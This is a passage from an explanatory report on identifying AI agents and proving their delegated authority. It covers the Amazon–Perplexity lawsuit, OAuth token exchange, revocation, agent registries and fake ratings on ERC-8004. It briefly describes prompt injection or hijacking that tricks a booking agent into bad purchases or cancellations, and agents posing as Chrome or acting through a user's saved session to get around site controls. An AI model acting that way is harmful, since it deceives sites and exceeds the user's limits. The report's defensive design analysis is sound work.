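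Search Engine Journal summarises Perplexity's position as being that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions. On this view, a customer who may visit Amazon may send her agent there too. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), however, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had earlier held that a platform could shut out a third party even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Comet's assistant while the case continued.

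The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depends on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the judges, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as her tool, and that Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots and returning instructions.

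The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent, because the fraud law is partly a criminal law. But they kept the ruling narrow, saying that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its own users through its terms of service. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

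*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then changed its approach and, on 21 September, filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before the filing. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while it browses and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords.

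The courts have decided only, for now, that Perplexity probably doesn't break hacking laws when its assistant works unannounced through the user's own browser, which leaves open whether an agent must announce itself. The ruling weakens Srinivasan's earlier argument that a site could use signed credentials to strengthen a computer-fraud case. When the agent runs on the user's computer, the party who bypassed the site's access controls may be the customer, and few shops want to sue their customers. The argument may still hold for agents whose operators connect to sites from their own servers. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says that the opinion gives courts reason to look closely at what each provider does, and that a provider that does too much may become the legally relevant actor.

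Comet's design also creates a technical difficulty for Web Bot Auth. An operator that runs its agents on its own servers can keep the secret key there. If the requests come from millions of customers' laptops, the operator can either put a copy of the key on each laptop, where someone will extract it, or have its servers sign each request remotely. Remote signing is feasible, but it lets the operator see which sites each user visits. Giving every laptop its own key would avoid that, but the key would identify the laptop.

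An agent may also have an honest reason to call itself Chrome. Meunier points out that it may use the same browser code as Chrome and need to say so for pages to display properly. With a separate signature, the agent could report its browser code accurately and still identify its operator. Perplexity could have announced the assistant with something like this, and Amazon alleges that Perplexity deliberately chose not to.

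Amazon wanted to know which visitors were Comet's assistant so that it could keep it out. Educated Guesswork separates three complaints in the lawsuit, which are that Comet has security problems, that it deprives users of Amazon's personalised shopping, and that it poses as Chrome. Only the third is about identity, and the second is at least partly about Amazon's business. Amazon has a reasonable case that it should know when an outside company is steering a customer's purchases. But if agents had to identify themselves and shops could refuse any of them, shops could choose their customers' software. As long as operators expect agents that identify themselves honestly to be turned away, some will prefer not to sign their agents' requests.

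### What identifiers reveal about people

Even an agent that a site welcomes may reveal too much about its user. If the traveller's agent shows the same ID to an airline, a clinic and a recruiter, anyone who obtains all three sets of records can link them. Websites and data brokers already link records of people's browsing. Flanagan argues that agents could make this worse because their requests can reveal purposes as well as visits. Looking at several airlines' websites reveals little about the traveller, but her instructions to an agent might reveal that she has a medical condition, can't pay more than a certain amount and is flying to a job interview that she is hiding from her employer.

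How much an ID reveals depends on what it names. A large operator's Web Bot Auth signature reveals little about any one user, since all the operator's users share it. But if someone runs her own agent from her own domain, her key identifies her everywhere. Meunier also warns that sites may use several systems together, such as one to identify the organisation and another to limit each user's requests, so designers have to consider how private the combination is.

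Counterparties need different information. The airline needs the passenger's name to issue a ticket, but the forty hotels that her agent only looked at don't. Designers have proposed several ways to give counterparties less information, and each reduces accountability.

**Pseudonymous IDs** replace the name with a number or key. In CAIP-122, which Srinivasan describes, a site sends the agent a random challenge, and the agent signs it to prove that it controls a digital wallet. The wallet can build a reputation, such as 10,000 transactions without a violation. But if the agent uses the same wallet everywhere, its visits can be linked, and one purchase under a real name can tie them all to that name. Using a different pseudonym for each site prevents this, but sites then cannot warn each other about a bad customer. Where pseudonyms are free, a banned agent can also return with a new one. Free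 pseudonyms also make possible a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities.

**Selective disclosure** lets an agent prove one fact and hide the others. The traveller shows her documents once to an issuer, which signs a credential listing her name, country and adult status. When a site asks for her age group, her software computes a proof that a valid credential from that issuer lists her as an adult. The site checks the proof with the issuer's public key and never sees her name. Some schemes also make each proof look unrelated to the last, so two sites can't match her visits by comparing proofs.

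Anonymous credentials make it hard to find who is responsible when something goes wrong. The site knows only that some adult with a valid credential sent the agent, which may describe millions of people. The issuer can't easily cancel the offender's credential either, because nobody knows which one it was. Designers can limit the damage by issuing a fixed number of single-use tokens, an approach that already exists for web searches. This works well against an agent that floods a site with requests, but does almost nothing to stop a single fraudulent purchase.

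**An intermediary** that holds the real identity, as Chan and colleagues suggest, preserves the most accountability of these options, since a wronged airline can eventually find the traveller. But the airline must follow whatever legal process the intermediary demands, which is hardly worthwhile for a small loss and may fail across borders. The intermediary also becomes a valuable target, and users have to trust its promises. Chen (2026) reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that Perplexity faces a class action over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history worked properly. The allegation is still unproven, but it shows why the company that runs the agent may be a poor choice for this role. A separate firm that checks identities and never sees the agent's visits would know less about the user.

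**Proof of personhood** shows that a real person is responsible without showing who. If each person can get only one such credential, it becomes much harder to invent a thousand fake customers. However, the credential doesn't show how many agents the person runs, and people can lend or sell it. It also doesn't tell a wronged counterparty whom to pursue, so an airline trying to recover $480 would know that a person was behind the booking but not that person's name.

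## Delegated authority and how it is proved and withdrawn

The airline can confirm that a request comes from the booking agency's agent and that a real traveller is behind it, yet still not know whether she agreed to this fare. A bank can recognise a customer's accountant without letting him empty her account, and an airline also needs to distinguish between who an agent is and what it is authorised to do.

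*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft posted to the IETF, divides permission into two questions. The first is whether the agent may take this kind of action, and the second is whether the person it acts for has a right to the specific thing the action would change. For example, the agency's agent may have general permission to cancel bookings. If someone tricks it into trying to cancel a stranger's booking, the request passes the first check and should fail the second. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a "confused deputy". Giving the agent all of the traveller's rights would settle the second question, but anyone who hijacked the agent could then do everything she can.

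The law also separates identity from authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider would think she had allowed, even if she hadn't. It is unclear how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents. But an airline that can see the limits the traveller set has a much weaker excuse for selling her agent a fare she ruled out.

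### From an OAuth grant to a sub-agent's token

The traveller could paste her card number into her assistant's instructions and tell it to stay within budget. South and colleagues advise against this, because the budget then depends on the model behaving well and resisting manipulation. They prefer that a booking service store the card and enforce the limit itself. With OAuth, she would give her assistant access to her account at the agency as follows:

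1. The assistant sends her browser to the agency's authorisation server, which issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants, such as "search fares" and "book". OAuth calls these permissions scopes.
2. She logs in to the agency and approves the list.
3. The server sends back a one-time code, which the assistant swaps for an access token.
4. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The agency's booking system checks that the token is genuine and in date, and that it covers the request.

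Now suppose the assistant starts a sub-agent just to compare fares. If it handed over its own token, the sub-agent could also book. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard, specify a way to get a weaker token:

1. The assistant sends the authorisation server its own token and a second token that identifies the sub-agent.
2. It names the service where the sub-agent will use the new token, and asks for "search fares" only.
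3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its policy allows the delegation.
4. The server issues a new token, often a short-lived one, that names the traveller as the person represented and the sub-agent as the current actor.

If the assistant leaves out the token identifying the sub-agent, the new token identifies only the traveller. The service then can't distinguish the sub-agent from her, which the standard calls impersonation. Identifying both improves accountability because the service's records can show who gave permission and which agent used it.

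The sub-agent can repeat the exchange for another agent, and the new token can list the earlier actors in order. But the standard requires services to ignore those earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The list also contains only identities, so the airline could see which agents a permission passed through but not what each was allowed to do.

### Each step may only narrow authority

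An agent shouldn't be able to pass on more authority than it has. Engineers call this narrowing "attenuation". If each grant *G* is the set of purchases it permits, the authority left at the end of a chain of three grants is their intersection:

*A* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ *G*₃

After her trouble with the $480 ticket, the traveller gives her assistant stricter instructions. At 09:00 on Monday, she gives it 24 hours to buy a refundable fare for up to $400. The assistant passes the job to the agency's agent, but holds back $20 for the agency's fee and allows only 12 hours. The agency's agent passes the job to a ticket wholesaler's agent, carelessly using the agency's default terms.

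| Grant | Price limit | Fares | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to her assistant | $400 | Refundable only | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Assistant to the agency's agent | $380 | Refundable only | Monday 21:00 |
| Agency's agent to the wholesaler's agent | $450 | Any | Wednesday 09:00 |
| **Effective authority** | **$380** | **Refundable only** | **Monday 21:00** |

One unchecked step can defeat the checks made at the others. If the airline checks only the last grant, the wholesaler's agent can buy a non-refundable ticket for $430 on Tuesday afternoon. That purchase breaks all three of the traveller's conditions, even though every agent used a genuine token.

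The airline could apply the intersection and still sell a refundable ticket for $370 on Monday, or it could reject the whole chain because the third grant exceeds the second. Reece requires that the recipient of a request be able to detect such an excess from the chain itself. Rejection is less convenient, but it would reveal the agency's mistake.

Some conditions are harder to compare than numbers. For example, "refundable" could mean money back or a voucher. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate plain instructions into precise rules for the user to review. An agent that receives a task would reply with its precise interpretation of the limits, for the agent that assigned it or the user to approve. The researchers concede that users may miss translation errors and that an attacker could manipulate the model.

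The intersection also limits each purchase but not the total. If the assistant hires two agencies and gives each a $400 limit, both can buy a $400 ticket within the rules, and the traveller pays $800. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving money against a shared total before issuing a single-use credential. If the total were $400, reserving money for the first agency would leave too little for the second. This requires both agencies' requests to go through a common record, so copying the limit into each token isn't enough.

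A grant can also require the traveller's approval at the time of purchase, for example for any fare above $300. In Reece's requirements, later agents may lower that threshold but not raise or remove it. The traveller's approval must be for the exact ticket, and nobody may use it twice.

### Why an outsider can't check the chain

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone holding it can use it. The wholesaler's agent might present one with a limit of $450 and a valid signature from the agency's authorisation server. The signature proves that the agency's server issued the token, but not that the traveller agreed to $450. Token exchange can narrow permissions, but whether it does depends on the server's policy, and the airline can't see whether the server followed that policy.

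The airline could ask each company in the chain to confirm its grant. Reece objects that doing this for every request adds delay, fails when one of those companies is offline, and reveals when and where the agent is being used. The companies also often have no agreement to answer each other's questions.

Another approach is to put the whole chain into the token. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points to two formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let a holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. A Macaroon does this with a keyed hash, *H*, which combines a secret with a piece of text:

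- *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, token number), where *K* is the issuer's secret key
- *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "at most $400")
- *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "at most $380")

Each holder passes on the list of restrictions and only the latest code. Nobody can work backwards from *s*₂ to *s*₁, so the agency can't remove the $380 limit. It could add "at most $450", but the $380 limit would still apply, so the token produces the intersection automatically. However, checking a Macaroon requires *K*, which normally only the issuer has. Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so the airline could check one itself.

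The airline would still need to know whose public key it was using. Reece distinguishes getting a key, which shared infrastructure can make easy, from establishing that the key belongs to the real company, which always takes some initial act of trust. After that first contact, the company can sign each new key with its previous one, so the airline doesn't have to establish trust again.

Even a perfect chain proves only that the request was within the limits. A prompt injection could still cause the assistant to buy a terrible refundable flight for $380. The assistant may also have a way around the chain, such as the traveller's saved password or logged-in browser. Reece's requirements don't cover that case. Preventing it requires keeping those credentials away from the assistant or having the airline reject them when an agent uses them.

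### Withdrawing permission

The traveller may change her mind, or her assistant's operator may discover that someone has hijacked the assistant. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will still accept the token after permission is withdrawn. An agent that performs *r* actions a minute can then perform up to *r* × *T* more actions, where *T* is the number of minutes left on its token. At 1,000 actions a minute, an agent with a new one-hour token could perform up to 60,000 actions.

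A travel assistant would rarely work that fast, but South describes an advertising agent that could make hundreds of changes to a budget in seconds. Chains of agents can also lengthen the delay. Jones and colleagues note that exchanging a token doesn't closely link the new token to the old one, and that whether withdrawing the old one also withdraws the new one depends on the system. Two further agents could each exchange a token just before it expires and receive a new one that lasts a full hour. If the servers don't check for withdrawals either, the permission can last almost three hours, long enough for nearly 180,000 actions.

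The table compares the main remedies for a single token at the same speed.

| Method | Most actions after withdrawal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 60,000 | Long delay |
| One-minute token | 1,000 | The agent needs a new token every minute |
| Status list, refreshed every five minutes | 5,000 | The service relies on a copy that may be out of date |
| Live check before each action | Close to zero | 60,000 queries an hour, and the issuer sees every use |
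| Token limited to 100 uses | 100 | Services must share a count of the uses |

A status list is a published list of withdrawn credentials that a service can download and check locally. The figure of 5,000 assumes that the issuer updates the list immediately and that the service stops accepting tokens if it can't get a fresh copy. A service that does live checks must similarly choose whether to accept tokens when the issuer is offline. If it does, an attacker has a reason to knock the issuer offline.

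South favours limiting how many times a token can be used, because this caps the damage even when a withdrawal arrives late. The cap is weaker if the agent can show copies of the same token to many services that don't share a count. He also describes the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets an issuer notify services of a withdrawal almost immediately, provided it knows which services to notify. Even so, he calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of tokens that agents narrow offline. Cancelling a hijacked agent's tokens may leave its registration in place, so the operator has to delete that as well.

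The right check depends on the action. For a fare search, the airline could reasonably accept a token that is a few minutes out of date. Before charging $380, it should check the token's current status, since one extra query is much less trouble than a disputed ticket. Live checks would work less well for an agent making thousands of tiny purchases, where a strict total budget may be more practical.

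### The competing proposals

The proposals differ mainly in whether a service consults a central provider or checks proof contained in the credential. South and colleagues began with the first approach in January 2025, extending OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "log in with Google" buttons. The login provider issues the user's normal identity token, and a second token describes the agent. The user then signs a third token that refers to the other two and sets limits and an expiry time. A service can verify the user's and the agent's tokens with the login provider.

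This builds on software that many companies already have, but a user may have to sign in separately for every service her agent visits, and the login provider could track those visits. The agent could avoid the repeated sign-ins by presenting the user's signed token directly, but this gives weaker assurance that the permission is current. Another option is verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed statements that a service can check without relying on one login provider. These offer more privacy but have less mature tools for renewal and revocation.

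Tobin South, the lead author, also led the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, a survey and agenda that doesn't define a new protocol. South concludes that existing OAuth systems work well when one organisation controls the agent, its tools and the logins, and the user is present. They work much less well for jobs that take days or cross company boundaries. He recommends token exchange for centrally managed systems and formats like Biscuits for looser networks of agents.

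Many of the competing details are now in IETF drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless updated, so a long list of drafts shows interest more than agreement. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest backing. It applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. The WIMSE group adopted it and replaced it with its own draft by September 2026. Kasselman and colleagues work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, so the approach has a good chance of reaching products.

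Other drafts propose ways to fill the gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) sets out a consistent way to record who acts for whom across several types of OAuth token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines several OAuth extensions into one system that includes evidence of the user's consent. Reece sets a demanding test for the other drafts but proposes no mechanism himself. He argues that no widely used system lets an outside company check a narrowed delegation chain locally while also supporting revocation and records that several companies can piece together.

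KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) takes the second approach. Despite its name, it is a specification for identity and delegation. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), the identity company Vouched donated the specification in March 2026, and the foundation renamed it in April. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, which is linked to public keys and needn't come from a central login provider. The agent carries its delegated permissions as verifiable credentials.

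KYA-OS has three levels. The first accepts ordinary login tokens, the second adds credential-based delegation and revocation, and the third adds permanent audit records and management of agents throughout their lifetime. A first-level product needn't support revocation, so a company should ask which level a product supports. The Decentralized Identity Foundation reports demonstrations in which agents completed purchases, but these are weak evidence of how well the system would handle fraud or urgent withdrawal of authority on a large scale. The foundation also advertises verification between organisations without prior coordination. This may remove the need for a contract between each pair of companies, but a company would still need some basis for trusting another it has never dealt with.

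The two approaches can be combined, since a login token can contain a verifiable credential. OAuth extensions have a strong advantage inside companies because the necessary servers are already running there. The case for portable credentials is stronger when an airline receives a request from three companies it has never dealt with, but both approaches are least tested in that situation.

### Why not simply block delegation?

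If an airline refuses every delegated request to avoid these difficulties, some agents will use the traveller's browser session instead and appear to be her. South notes that agents which operate websites directly already bypass the controls on programming interfaces. An agent in her session would have all of her rights on the airline's site, whereas a delegated agent could have been limited to spending $380 before a deadline.

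An operator could forbid its agent to delegate. That would keep the chain of delegation short, but the same agent would then need permission to read the user's calendar, search unfamiliar websites and make payments. A sub-agent with a search-only token can't buy anything, even if it reads a malicious page. This limit only protects the user if the sub-agent can't pass bad instructions back to an agent that can make payments.

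A ban also affects people who can't easily do the task themselves. Flanagan gives the example of someone who needs an agent to navigate websites because of a disability. South and colleagues say Australia's age limits for social media may unintentionally shut out agents acting for adults. They propose letting platforms admit agents linked to verified people, under controlled conditions.

Some refusals are still sensible. An airline can reject a chain it can't verify, limit how long chains can be, or insist that the traveller approve a non-refundable purchase herself. A bank might refuse delegated transfers above a certain amount because it may not be able to recover the money.

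## Registries, discovery and reputation

Suppose the traveller's assistant also has to book a guesthouse in Lisbon through an agent it has never dealt with. It needs to find that agent, a name that will keep referring to the same agent, and some evidence that the guesthouse exists and honours its bookings. People use "agent registry" for any system that names agents, helps others find them, or vouches for them. A system can be good at one of these jobs and useless at another. A phone book, for example, names people and helps callers find them, but it doesn't show whether they are trustworthy.

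### Names tied to domains

The Agent Name Service (ANS) mainly does naming. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an April 2026 draft, build each name from a version number and a domain, such as ans://v1.0.0.rooms.example.com. The guesthouse would register its agent as follows:

1. It sends a registration authority the domain, the version number, at least one address where the agent answers, and a public key.
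2. The authority asks it to publish a particular value on the domain, which only someone who controls the domain can do.
3. The authority arranges two certificates. An ordinary web certificate covers the domain and survives software updates, while a second one, from a private issuer, covers this exact version.
4. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record in which others can detect later changes or deletions.
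5. The guesthouse adds records to its domain that point to the log entry.

The traveller's assistant can then check only the web certificate (Bronze), also compare it with a fingerprint in the domain's records (Silver), or check the log as well (Gold). These labels describe what the caller checked, so an agent can't earn a Gold rating to advertise.

Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with the example of a company that is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An impostor has registered a similar-looking domain and has a valid certificate for it. But the minimum ANS registration wouldn't stop this impostor, who controls the similar-looking domain and could pass even the Gold checks. The payer would have to know the supplier's real domain or ask for something more, such as a Legal Entity Identifier, an international ID number for organisations that is optional in ANS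 registrations.

ANS requires a new version number and registration whenever an agent's software changes, but the authority must rely on the operator to report the change. The draft leaves checks on the running software to future work.

ANS names also don't identify instances. The draft's targets are 1,000 registrations an hour and a typical activation time of under two minutes, which is too slow for sub-agents that last only seconds. The owner of one domain can create any number of subdomains, so a large number of ANS names may belong to only a few companies.

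The registration authority has the most power in this system. It can revoke a name, and must do so if the domain passes to another operator. Outside monitors can only report problems, and the authority may not act on a single monitor's report. Anyone may run an authority or a log, but a network of competing authorities is still only planned. Until that network exists, one company may run both the authority and the log, and an attacker who took over that company could forge entries. The draft's main defence against this is to publish fingerprints of the log on an independent ledger.

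GoDaddy, which sells domain names and employs Courtney, already runs its own implementation of ANS with a searchable registry. According to Open Source Watch, ANS would take some control away from AI platforms that have their own directories, but it is still mostly a plan. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch the service, and the specifications on the project's site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, are still drafts.

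### Search without a master list

An assistant can't look up a guesthouse by name if it has never heard of it. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* explains that an AI system can normally use only the tools and agents that someone has already connected to it, though hundreds of thousands exist. Connecting them all wouldn't work either. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) points out that most language models choose a tool by reading every available description, which soon takes up too much of the text a model can handle at once.

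Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) moves this choice to search services:

1. The guesthouse publishes a file on its own domain that describes what its agent does and how to reach it.
2. Discovery services collect such files, much as search engines collect web pages.
3. The traveller's assistant sends a service a request in ordinary language, such as "book a room in central Lisbon".
4. The service returns a ranked list of matches, with each provider's name and address.
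5. The assistant chooses one and contacts it through A2A, MCP or another protocol.

Owners control their own entries, but Microsoft says, "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." Microsoft considers this a strength, because a hospital and a game studio want different answers. It suits the guesthouse less well. The documentation for *ard-publish*, a tool for creating these files, warns that publishing a file doesn't get it indexed, and that one public registry looks only at a list of 100,000 leading domains, which is unlikely to include a family guesthouse. If the assistant's maker also runs the discovery service, it could favour its commercial partners without breaking ARD's rules.

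Companies also keep registries for their own staff and software. GitHub's agent finder, for example, can search a public catalogue that GitHub curates or a customer's private one. A bank could list only agents that its security team has approved. A listing would then be a reason to trust an agent, but only the bank's own systems would benefit.

Connecting these private lists is difficult when each cloud provider describes agents differently. HKU SPACE's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* notes that every pair of registries then needs its own connector, and presents ARD as a common format that would avoid this. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gave feedback on the specification. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* says that customers of the company's Agent Platform will be able to connect their internal registries to the wider network. Each company would still decide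 which agents its registry lists.

### One chip, one identity

Neither ANS nor ARD makes it hard for one person to appear as a thousand. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, an October 2026 draft by a single author, proposes to tie identities to physical hardware:

1. An applicant proves to a registrar that it controls a particular security chip, either built into a computer or in a portable token. The chip's manufacturer must have signed a statement that it is genuine.
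2. A central registry checks that the chip has never backed another identity.
3. The registry assigns a permanent identifier, and the registrar issues ordinary OAuth tokens for use with other services.

A chip can't back a second identity, even after its owner retires the first. Registrars would compete for customers, but a single organisation would run the registry for the whole world, because two registries could each give the same chip an identity. A governance body could replace that organisation, but nobody could revoke or erase an identity. A fraudulent guesthouse, for example, would keep its identifier, and each service would have to refuse it separately.

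The design makes identities scarce by tying them to hardware chips, but large companies already own many of those chips. An operator with 10,000 suitable servers could have 10,000 top-tier identities. A developer who rents cloud computers usually gets a virtual chip, which Drake puts in a lower tier because whoever runs the infrastructure can often create more of them. A software-only tier keeps the system open to applicants without any hardware, but services that accept it lose whatever protection the chips provide.

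### ERC-8004 and open registration

ERC-8004 attempts all three jobs without anyone deciding who may join. It is a proposed standard for blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers store and no single company can rewrite. Each blockchain has three registries:

- The identity registry gives an agent a number and a digital token that proves ownership. The token links to a file that describes the agent and its services.
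- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each has a numerical value and optional tags such as "uptime" or "quality".
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by someone who repeats the job and loses money if the answer is wrong.

The token's owner controls the entry and can sell it, along with the ratings attached to its number. A commenter in the *ERC-8004* forum thread objects that the system registers service addresses rather than agents, and that an address may not have an agent behind it.

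The rules for ratings in *ERC-8004* became looser as the design developed. The original version (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted a job. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, also limited scores to between 0 and 100, but acknowledged that people could still inflate reputations with false identities. The version launched in January 2026 has neither restriction. The permission requirement was flawed because a dishonest agent could authorise only friendly clients. Under the launched version, any account can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators, and the owner can get around that exclusion by opening another account.

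### What three and a half months of records contain

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026. Nobody had deployed the validation registry on any of them, so the study covers only identity and reputation.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
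| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Suspect share of reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Suspect share of ratings | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with nothing left after removal of suspect ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations had a valid file that declared a service. The paper's abstract calls these services live, but the count includes any valid file that mentions one, so fewer may have worked. The count also excludes any working agent with a badly formatted file. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid, but 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain, shared the same stock description of a trading agent.

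Some of this is harmless. People reserve domain names without building websites, and platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate owners. Still, the number of registrations is a very poor measure of how many agents exist.

The ratings have worse problems. Under the same tag, some reviewers used a scale of 0–5 and others 0–100, and on Base hundreds of reviewers entered an agent's revenue in dollars. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings included no evidence of a payment or task. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a score of 100 for "privacy" with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." According to QuickNode, a different agent on another chain had received the same score and comment a day earlier.

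A plain average of such ratings is easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero, and the contract would have accepted it. Limiting ratings to 0–100 prevents this trick but not repetition. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 can reach 90 with ten fake scores of 100, and the typical agent in the study needed only one. The median cost of posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

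This attack partly targets callers who count ratings from any reviewer, which ERC-8004 advises against. Its summary function requires callers to list the reviewers to include, so a fake rating has no effect if its author isn't on the list. ERC-8004's designers expected other services to assess which reviewers to trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services don't exist yet, which leaves a newcomer with little basis for choosing reviewers.

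### How the researchers found suspect reviewers

A new blockchain account can't normally post a rating until someone sends it coins to pay the transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to whoever first funded it, then traced that funder the same way. They treated accounts with a common origin as a suspect group, even when the accounts were on different chains.

This method can flag innocent people, because two strangers who buy coins from the same exchange may both receive their first coins from the exchange's account. The researchers excluded automated contracts as funders but apparently didn't exclude exchanges. The method can also miss an attacker who funds each account from a different source. The 90.6% figure for Base is therefore better read as the share of reviewers with a suspicious funding link than as the share proven to be fake.

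Many of these accounts behaved in ways that are harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. So even if the funding method flags too many people, most ratings on BNB Smart Chain are close to worthless.

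On Ethereum, suspect ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings. They reached 81% of the chain's rated agents that had a valid file and a declared service, which are the agents a customer would be most likely to choose. On Base, they reached almost all rated agents, including 98.5% of those with no file, which looks more like automated filler than an attempt to promote particular agents. The study doesn't establish that the ratings caused anyone to lose money. The median agent on Base with payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents in total.

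Open registration worked tolerably for naming, since each number still leads to one entry and one owner. Search can hide empty entries. Vouching failed because the registry let unlimited free identities vouch for one another. The web also has open registration, but recommendations from a thousand new domains don't make people trust a site. ANS would have the same weakness as the registry if a rating service counted every subdomain as a separate reviewer.

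### Repairing the ratings

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that search tools can hide inactive ones. They would give each type of rating a fixed unit and range, replace the average with a median or trimmed mean, and cap each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also want each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, and to cost more if it has more influence. A default filter would group reviewers by funding source or verified identity and stop anyone in an owner's group from rating the owner's agent. Xiong and colleagues didn't build or test these proposals.

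Some of these changes would do little on their own. A median resists manipulation only while fake ratings are in the minority, and on Base 92.6% of ratings were suspect. Requiring a payment doesn't rule out fakes, because an owner can pay their own agent from another account and get the money back. If a filter based on funding were public, attackers would learn to vary their funding, and the filter would still group exchange customers together.

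Giving less weight to agents with few ratings can even favor attackers over honest newcomers. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight only at 1,024 ratings. An attacker could buy that many ratings for $2.76 at the median fee on Base, while an honest newcomer would have to find 1,024 customers willing to rate it.

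### Who pays to keep out fake identities

Any serious remedy has to make identities or ratings cost something, and the cost also falls on honest people.

| Remedy | Attacker | Small honest developer | User who wants privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Pays for every identity, but can reuse each one | Pays a small sum | Loses little if she can pay without giving her name |
| Deposit | Loses money only if caught | Must tie up cash and risks false complaints | Can stay pseudonymous, though the payment may be traceable |
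| Hardware | Needs a device for every identity | Buys a token or accepts a lower tier | Needn't give her name, but a permanent identifier links her activity |
| Legal identity | Needs stolen documents or shell companies | Faces paperwork and may not qualify | Has to reveal herself to someone |

How a fee is designed matters more than its size. If each reviewer on Base had paid $5 to join, the roughly 2,800 suspect accounts would have cost about $14,000, far more than it would be worth spending to cheat for most agents there. But the same fee would have cost the 20 linked reviewers on BNB Smart Chain only $100, or less than half a cent for each of their ratings. A joining fee therefore needs to be paired with a limit on each reviewer's influence. The fee also deters honest reviews, since few people would pay $5 to comment on a 70-cent purchase.

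Deposits are fairer in principle because honest participants get their money back. However, somebody has to decide who was dishonest, and a rival could use complaints to freeze a small developer's deposit. Deposits suit large transactions better, where a dispute is worth the trouble.

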